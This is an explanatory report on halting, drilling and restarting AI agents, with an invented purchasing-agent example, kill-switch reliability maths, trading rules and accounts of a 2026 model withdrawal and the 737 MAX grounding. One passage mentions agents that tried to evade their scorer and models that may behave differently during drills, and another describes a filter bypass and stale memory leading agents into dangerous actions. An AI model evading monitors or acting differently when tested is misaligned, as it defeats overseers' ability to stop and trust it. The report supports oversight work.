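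The decision is the easiest step to shorten here, but only if the trigger is rarely wrong, which is hard to achieve because most alarms about rare harms are false. Once the pause is automatic, detection accounts for 60 of the remaining 80 orders, so it is the next step to improve.

Advertised speeds often cover only part of the time it takes to stop an agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legally binding limits on agents, cites the chip maker NVIDIA's statement that its Sentry design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. An agent that orders too many filters would not trigger the quarantine, because it never crosses that boundary. Someone would still have to notice the fault and decide to act, and instant quarantine would then prevent only the last 20 of the 280 orders. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for clearing an alarm, by contrast,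 mainly covers the time taken to decide.

When a fault develops slowly, better detection matters more than a faster decision. In the earlier example of drift, about 2,880 extra faulty orders would have gone out over the four days before the trigger fired. Making the final decision five minutes sooner would have prevented about four faulty orders, so the company should spend its money on detection.

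Companies can also limit the damage an agent does after its credential is revoked by making credentials expire after a set number of operations instead of a set time. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, simulated agents that kept using a credential after its issuer had revoked it. An agent performing 100 operations per time step, with a credential that lasted 60 steps, completed 6,000 unauthorised operations. With a credential that expired after 50 operations, it completed 50, and a faster agent could not have completed more. The simulation is more an illustration of the arithmetic than a test of it, because the results follow almost directly from the settings.

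If a supplier's website accepts an existing login session for an hour after the company cancels the login, the purchasing agent could place 2,400 more orders. If each session expired after 20 orders, the agent could place at most 20 more. But the limit applies to each login separately, so an agent with logins for 30 suppliers could place 600. The limit also doesn't reduce the number of orders placed before the company cancels the login.

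### Checking that every site has stopped

A "cancelled" message is weak evidence that an agent has stopped. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a controller that receives a successful cancellation response, revokes the agent's token and detects that the local program has exited. But a queue on another company's system has already accepted a message, and a remote program can still act on it.

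They therefore allow three results: stopped, not stopped and indeterminate. Missing evidence makes the result indeterminate, however long the wait. If the cloud company does not reply after a halt, the purchasing agent's company should report five sites stopped and one unknown, rather than leave out the sixth site and report 100%. A service that offers no way to check whether it has stopped can never count as stopped, which is a good reason to ask about checks before signing a contract.

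Zhu and Wang also ran a small set of scripted tests without real outside providers. Late actions still went through when the controller only cancelled the task or only revoked its authority, but failed when the controller also installed a block at the point where the action would take effect. For the purchasing agent, that point is the supplier's website or the bank.

Common software for building agents has similar gaps. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the pause, cancel and timeout controls in six widely used frameworks, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. A sound control should meet four conditions:

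- No action takes effect between a pause and the person's decision.
- A rejected action never takes effect.
- No action happens twice when the agent resumes.
- Nothing takes effect after the software reports a cancellation or timeout.

None of the six frameworks passed every condition that applied to it. Five of them can ask for approval before an action, and in all five, the pause held one action while another from the same step went ahead. When Khan connected real models to unmodified frameworks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. It may be rarer in ordinary use, because the models made changes one at a time in more natural customer-service tasks.

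A tester can check the purchasing agent for this flaw in a few minutes by making it request two orders at once from a dummy supplier, leaving the first waiting for approval and seeing whether the second arrives. Khan's remedy is a separate program that every action has to pass through. It blocked every violation in the tests, but it works only if the agent has no other way to reach outside systems.

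Memory can also outlast a halt. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), researchers let an agent retrieve a policy that was no longer valid. In 62 runs, the agent did something dangerous as a result and then recorded its decision in a journal. A second agent that read the journal repeated the dangerous action in 42 of those runs, although nobody had shown it the old policy. Filtering what the second agent could read reduced this to 13 runs. A company that replaces a faulty purchasing agent should therefore also check any shared notes.

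### How often the stop itself fails

Suppose the company has arranged for its bank to block the agent's payments if the controlling program stops responding. It expects to need this about once every five years. In the meantime, the arrangement could fail without anyone noticing, perhaps because the bank changes its emergency number or the manager authorised to call leaves the company.

Process engineers have a simple way to estimate this risk. In its *Partial Proof Testing Example*, HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses the approximation

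average probability of failure on demand = λT / 2

where λ is the rate of hidden failures and T is the time between tests. A failure is equally likely at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval.

If the bank arrangement develops hidden failures at a rate of 0.02 a month and is tested yearly, the probability that the block is broken when the company needs it is approximately 0.02 × 12 / 2 = 0.12, or about one in eight. Monthly tests reduce the probability to 0.01. This approximation slightly overstates large values (the exact yearly figure is 0.11), and HSE limits it to functions needed no more than about once a year.

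IEC 61508, the general standard behind the plant standard IEC 61511, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. For rarely needed functions, level 1 means a failure probability between 1% and 10%. Each higher level divides both limits by ten, so a level 4 function fails between 0.001% and 0.01% of the times it is needed. The bank arrangement would not reach level 1 with yearly tests, but monthly tests would give it the failure probability of a good level 1 function.

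That would not entitle the company to claim level 1. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg* explains that a level also requires fault-tolerant hardware and controls on systematic mistakes, such as design errors. Yokogawa sells industrial safety systems, but this requirement comes from the standard.

Incomplete tests can produce a misleadingly good figure. HSE gives the example of a valve whose failure probability is 0.032 if operators test it only every four years. Testing some of its parts every three months reduces the probability to 0.015. Even hourly tests of those parts would only reduce it to 0.014, because they don't cover the rest of the valve.

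The same would happen if the purchasing agent's company called the bank every month to check the number and the manager's authority but tested the block itself only once a year. Suppose the contact details fail at a rate of 0.015 per month and the block at 0.005. The failure probability is then 0.015 × 1 / 2 + 0.005 × 12 / 2 = 0.0375, nearly four times the result of a full monthly test. The block accounts for four-fifths of that probability.

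A second way to stop payments helps less than the company might expect, because one fault can disable both. If the second route had the same failure rate and monthly tests as the first, and the two failed independently, both would be out of order about once in 7,500 demands. The formulas in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) include a term for failures with a shared cause. If a tenth of failures disabled both routes, perhaps because both depend on the same office phone system, both would be out of order about once in 900 demands. Removing the shared cause would then help more than adding a third route.

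### Why software does not fit the formula

These calculations assume that parts fail at random, as worn valves do, but software does not wear out. If a revocation program crashes on every supplier name that contains an accent and on no others, ten copies will crash together, and a thousand tests with unaccented names will not reveal the fault. An update can also introduce a new fault the day after the program passes every test.

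*Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* observes that the average failure measure is aimed mainly at hardware. For software, it considers a different model, in which each demand is an independent trial with the same chance of failure. This model suits a revocation program that faces a stable mix of cases.

Integrity levels are much less suited to adaptive systems. An attacker looks for the one case where the stop fails, so failures may be far more common in a real attack than in tests. A capable model might also recognise a drill and behave differently, much as OpenAI's escaped agents tried to evade their scorer. Integrity levels are therefore most useful for the conventional parts of a stop, such as telephones, keys and power supplies. A company should not use them to claim that a model will obey an order to stop.

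### What a run of successful drills proves

If a stop failed 1% of the time, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A company that completes 300 independent drills without a failure can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate after n drills without a failure is about 3/n, so demonstrating a rate below 0.1% takes roughly 3,000 drills without a failure. One failure in 300 drills raises the limit to about 1.6%.

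The purchasing agent's specification calls for quarterly drills, so completing 300 drills would take 75 years. If all four drills in the first year succeeded, the results would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 53%. The drills are good for training staff and finding obvious faults, but they cannot establish a low failure rate. An automatic test that revokes and replaces a dummy key every day could complete 300 tests in about ten months.

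The result applies only to the conditions the company tested. If 280 drills took place during the day and 20 at night, the upper limit for nights would be about 14%. Daily tests of a dummy key do not show whether the manager will answer the phone. After a major update to the controlling program, earlier successes are weaker evidence because they came from different software.

### Running a drill without harming anyone

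The company should begin with a separate copy of the agent that deals with dummy suppliers and a dummy bank. There, testers can safely cause the worst faults, such as silencing the monitor, restarting the server halfway through a halt, or sending far more orders than usual.

A copy may differ from the real system, so the company also needs an occasional drill on the live agent. A reasonable plan has five steps:

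1. Choose a quiet period, and have a buyer confirm that the 60 essential items are in stock.
2. Have the agent order 4,000 filters from a supplier account that the company controls, so nobody packs real goods.
3. Let the trigger fire without warning the duty manager, and time detection, decision and effect separately.
4. Check every stop site, including existing login sessions, and have the buyer place a few essential orders by hand.
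5. Issue new credentials and bring the agent back through its normal restart procedure.

An observer should be able to end the drill at once if an essential item runs short or a real fault appears. The observer also has to tell the bank and the real suppliers beforehand, or they may treat the refused payments as fraud.

A hospital should be more cautious with a system that sorts urgent messages. Nurses could sort copies of the messages by hand while the system keeps working, which would test the fallback without delaying any patient's care. The hospital could test the technical halt separately, on one clinic's messages at a time.

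### What trading rules require

European rules already require automated trading systems to have a stop, called a kill function. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to test their trading systems and controls every year, including the kill function. The tests use twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the past six months, and must not affect live trading. If the purchasing agent's busiest minute had 90 orders, an equivalent test would halt it while it was handling 180 orders a minute.

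The kill function must let a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every market it uses. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2017), clarified that the function need not be a single button. The European Commission also requires alerts within five seconds of an event and periodic tests of emergency contacts, including outside trading hours. A purchasing company could copy the alert and testing rules at little expense.

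The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues, such as stock exchanges, to have a kill function that can cancel a member's unexecuted orders, for example when a technical fault prevents the member from doing so. This gives each trading firm a second stop outside its own systems, which might have helped Knight Capital in 2012. Venues must also keep members' tests separate from live trading, and may offer test symbols, which work like dummy stocks. The regulation explicitly requires venues to test their automatic halts for volatile prices periodically, but that requirement does not mention the kill function.

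Britain's banking supervisor, the PRA (2018), expects firms to assess their kill switches periodically, including how fast they work, and to document how they do so. It also says that a competent team that did not develop the code should carry out testing and record any material differences between the test and live systems.

Even long-standing rules leave gaps in practice. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten British trading firms and found that some tested their algorithms without formal written procedures. An ESMA briefing in February 2026 covered areas where national supervisors had taken different approaches, including how firms test.

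### What AI developers disclose

AI developers publish much less about testing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents using information available up to the end of 2025.

| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Documentation describes a way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Agent runs autonomously but has no documented stop | 4 |
| Developer discloses no internal safety results | 25 |
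| Public information documents third-party testing | 3 |

The four agents without a documented stop were Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. They may still have had one, because the researchers read public documents and did not test the agents. The researchers also asked developers for corrections, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. Some business platforms could only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment, which would discourage a company from using the stop for a small fault.

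A buyer comparing two agents would want to know how long each takes to halt under load and how often the halt fails, but can't learn either from a manual that only documents a "stop" button.

More recent evidence suggests that the gap persists. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (September 2026) reviewed 63 public documents about agents, including research papers. Only two clearly explained how to recover from or reverse the agent's actions, and only four clearly showed that whoever checked the agent's work was independent. The study does not estimate how common these controls are, since a system can have controls that its documents omit, but a customer who has only the documents cannot tell whether the controls exist.

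### Flattering figures and who should check them

Once customers and insurers start comparing these measures, companies will have a reason to make them look good. Suppose a company halts its agent ten times. Nine halts take two minutes each and the tenth takes three hours. The median is two minutes, but the agent could place 7,200 orders during the tenth halt. Companies should therefore publish the longest halt time as well as the median.

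A company can make its results look better by raising every trigger level to cut false stops, leaving difficult sites off the list to increase the share confirmed, or scheduling drills when its best manager is on duty. Publishing missed stops alongside false stops makes the first tactic visible. The other two are harder to detect from the figures alone, so someone outside the team that runs the agent has to choose which sites are listed and when some of the drills take place.

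For an ordinary purchasing agent, much of the checking can be cheap. The bank's records show when it accepted the agent's last payment, and suppliers' records show when they received its last order. These can establish the end of the halt time better than the company's own log. European trading firms already have to compare their logs with records from trading venues and brokers. An internal team that does not answer to the head of purchasing could do the rest of the checking.

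Systems that could seriously harm outsiders need outside testers as well. The FCA found that reviews by external auditors often led trading firms to make tracked improvements. Axios reported that the research nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them. A tester whom the company pays and can dismiss may still hesitate to publish bad results, so an insurer or regulator should ideally choose the tester.

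Perez would go further and give supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence behind a stop. Perez would also require operators to maintain a working stop at each site where someone can halt an agent. The second proposal depends on the first, because nobody can enforce that requirement without access to the test results.

A legal duty to test may be necessary because, as with stopping, the company pays for testing and other people receive much of the benefit. Suppose the company needs its bank to block payments once every five years, with $2 million of harm at stake each time. Moving from yearly to monthly tests reduces the chance that the block fails from 12% to 1%, which prevents an average of $44,000 of harm a year. If each of the 11 extra tests costs $1,000, they are worthwhile. But a company that bears only a tenth of the harm would save $4,400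 by spending $11,000, so it would probably keep testing once a year.

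## Deciding when a stopped system may run again

After a drill, staff restart an agent that was working properly, but after a real halt the agent may still have the fault that caused it. The company loses money every hour the agent is stopped. Yet a week without problems is not evidence that the fault is gone, because a stopped agent places no orders.

Suppose a company loses $10,000 a day while its purchasing agent is stopped, but other people would bear most of the harm if it failed again. The company then has a reason to restart the agent too early, just as it had a reason to stop it too late. The specification therefore needs a restart condition written before the halt.

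### How Anthropic's models came back

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had filters that sent risky requests, such as those about hacking, to a weaker model. The other, Claude Mythos 5, had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Amazon's researchers soon found a way around Fable's filters and told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the workaround to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else.

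Accounts of the next day differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models, without explaining the threat. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports the account of David Sacks, a White House adviser, who wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

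At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so by 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models from everyone.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it. In October, Perez still described the order as unpublished.

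Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of the bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. It said that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model it tried could write the single piece of attack code. If so, withdrawing Fable did little to hinder attackers. But Anthropic ran those tests itself while preparing to sell shares to the public, and it had a strong interest in getting the order lifted.

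The two sides also had no agreed way to end the halt. Lutnick's letter imposed the licence "until further notice", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for the criteria for restoring access, the timeline, and who would decide (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

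The models returned in stages. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, while Fable stayed offline. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, probably came back first because the government could list its users. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

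By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The percentage matters less than whether what gets through could help an attacker, and Anthropic says it is not detailed enough to do so.

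The classifier alone probably does not explain the government's change of mind. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old ones were already that strong, it is hard to see which standard they had failed. Lutnick's letter also relied on promises to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on release protocols, and to report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

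Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. The law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the licence and offers no notice, hearing or appeal.

Perez describes the restoration as sequenced and conditioned on evidence. That description is fair but incomplete, because the parties negotiated the conditions after the halt and kept the detailed terms private. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the restoration was due to improved safety and how much was due to the deal.

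Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale for such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed criteria are how much more a bypass lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps, how little effort it takes, and how easily others could find it. A shared scale might have shortened the June dispute, since Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion if weaker models could do the same. But the outline of the scale did not set a score at which a developer should withdraw a model or may bring it back.

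### How the 737 MAX returned to service

Aviation has a much more developed procedure. The first Boeing 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, killed 189 people. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told Boeing to change the flight-control software but let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime. It ordered pilots to follow a revised procedure if the software wrongly pushed the nose down. The second crash, in March 2019, killed 157 people, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

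The interim measure worked only if pilots recognised the fault and reacted in time. According to the FAA (2020), flight data from both crashes showed that the pilots could not do this. The regulator therefore required a design whose safety did not depend on how quickly a crew carried out an emergency procedure. A company should be equally wary of restarting its purchasing agent on the assumption that a buyer will spot the next bad order within minutes.

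The faulty software, called MCAS, relied on one sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the sensor gave a false reading, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from two sensors, act only once for each event, and leave pilots enough control to counter it.

The review also uncovered problems that had played no part in the crashes. One was an extremely unlikely computer failure that would have required the pilots to react quickly. Another was wiring that broke the separation rules. Boeing had to correct both before the aircraft could return to service.

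The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) shows how long the checks took. Engineers tested the software against failures until August 2020. Airline crews tried it in simulators, auditors examined how Boeing had developed it, and test pilots flew the modified aircraft. The FAA then took public comments and lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, 20 months after it began.

The FAA normally lets Boeing staff make some findings on its behalf. For this review it delegated none, and more than 40 of its own employees worked on it full time. Because the FAA had approved the original design, it also appointed a board of experts who had not taken part in that approval, including some from NASA and the Air Force. Flying reported that victims' families and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader still criticised the review and the FAA's ties to Boeing.

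After the new design was approved, each aircraft could return to service only once its airline had installed the changes, tested the sensors, made a check flight and trained its pilots. Other countries' regulators made their own decisions.

| | 737 MAX | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the order | 20 months | 18 days |
| Published test for lifting it | The ban is no longer necessary to address a safety emergency | None |
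| Who checked the fix | FAA, outside experts and foreign regulators | CAISI |
| Who lifted the order | FAA | Commerce Secretary |
| What replaced it | A public directive that lists the work each aircraft needs | Promises whose detailed terms are private |

### What carries over to software

Before a stopped AI agent runs again, engineers should look for faults beyond the one that caused the halt, check every running copy, and train the staff who will supervise it. Someone other than the developer should approve the restart.

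An approval should name an exact version of the model, the controlling program, its instructions and its tools, rather than cover the design permanently, because an agent can change the next day. If the provider can replace the model without notice, the approval may soon describe a system that no longer exists, so the contract should let the company stay on a named version. The company also has to freeze other changes during a trial, because if a trial takes four days and engineers change something every day, no version will complete it.

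Software can return to service gradually, which is a big advantage over aircraft. The purchasing agent can start with one order a minute, with a buyer approving each. An aircraft's first passenger flight exposes everyone on board to whatever risk remains, which helps justify 20 months of checks.

### Finding the cause or containing it

Suppose the agent ordered 4,000 air filters because the stock database had begun to count boxes instead of single filters. The agent read "12" as twelve filters when the warehouse had twelve full boxes. To confirm this, engineers should run the old version of the agent on the saved records and see whether it makes the same mistake. If it never does, they may have found the wrong cause.

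A model can respond differently to the same input, so one good replay of the new version is weak evidence that the fault is fixed. As with drills, it takes about 3,000 replays without the fault to show that it now occurs less than once in 1,000. A computer can run these overnight with dummy suppliers. Some replays should vary the case, for example by switching from boxes to kilograms.

If nobody finds the cause, the company can still restart the agent as long as something outside the model contains the harm, such as a rule in the controlling program that refuses any filter order. Anthropic's classifier was also a form of containment, because the model behind it kept its hacking ability. Containment can be good enough, but permission to run on that basis should expire after perhaps 30 days so that the temporary arrangement doesn't become permanent without anyone deciding to make it so.

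### Who approves, and when an order expires

The purchasing company already requires the heads of purchasing and finance to approve a restart. Both are responsible for the cost of an idle agent, so their agreement is a weak check. The company should add a named reviewer who reports to neither. An internal auditor is enough for most stops. If outsiders lost more than $100,000, or the cause is still unknown, the reviewer should be an engineer whom the company's insurer chooses and the company cannot dismiss.

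Independence from the company is not always enough. In June 2026, the same government department ordered the halt, tested the new safeguards and lifted the order. It did not formally have to convince anyone else that the halt was still necessary or that ending it was safe.

If a stop order had an expiry date, the agency would have to justify it again to keep it in force. The FAA's grounding order had no expiry date, but the FAA did state the conditions for lifting it. Lutnick's order had neither an expiry date nor a test for lifting it, and the AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for its orders. If Lutnick's order had expired every seven days, the department would have had to justify it again on 19 and 26 June. With 30-day orders, the FAA would have had to renew the 737 MAX grounding 20 times, which would have been little work compared with the rest of the review.

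Regular renewals, with reasons, would also help customers judge whether to wait or move to another model. Spencer Fane notes that an 18-day suspension falls between the short outages that contracts usually cover with credits and the long ones that may let a customer leave.

If an official misses the deadline, a dangerous system could start running again. To prevent this, the law could require the operator to meet a published restart condition even after the order lapses. Because waiting does not repair a fault, a company's own halt should not expire.

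### The restart condition for the purchasing agent

This invented condition applies once the company has revoked the agent's credentials. For a shorter suspension, the duty manager, acting alone, can let the agent resume after someone shows that the suspected order was permitted and harmless.

| Stage | What must happen first | How the agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Staff copy the records, and engineers reproduce the fault | A separate copy handles the case 3,000 times with dummy suppliers |
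| Supervised return | No replay repeats the fault, both department heads and the reviewer approve, and engineers issue new credentials | One order a minute for eight hours, with a buyer approving each |
| Limited return | None of those 480 orders repeats the fault | Ten orders a minute for three days, with a ceiling of 1.5 times normal weekly use instead of three |
| Normal running | Staff find no repeat in 1,500 orders chosen at random, and the reviewer approves again | 40 orders a minute, with the usual ceiling |

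If the fault recurs, the agent stops and needs new approval. Any change to the model, program, instructions or tools restarts the current stage. If engineers cannot reproduce the fault, the reviewer may allow a limited return for 30 days, as long as buyers order the affected items by hand.

A trial of 1,500 orders with no repeat of the fault shows, with 95% confidence, only that the fault affects fewer than about 0.2% of orders. At full speed, that rate could still mean 115 bad orders a day, so the ceiling has to stay in place after the agent resumes work.

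Four days of restricted running at $10,000 a day cost at most $40,000. That is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of the fault recurring and causing $2 million of harm by at least two percentage points. If the fault could do only $20,000 of harm, an hour of supervised running would be more proportionate.
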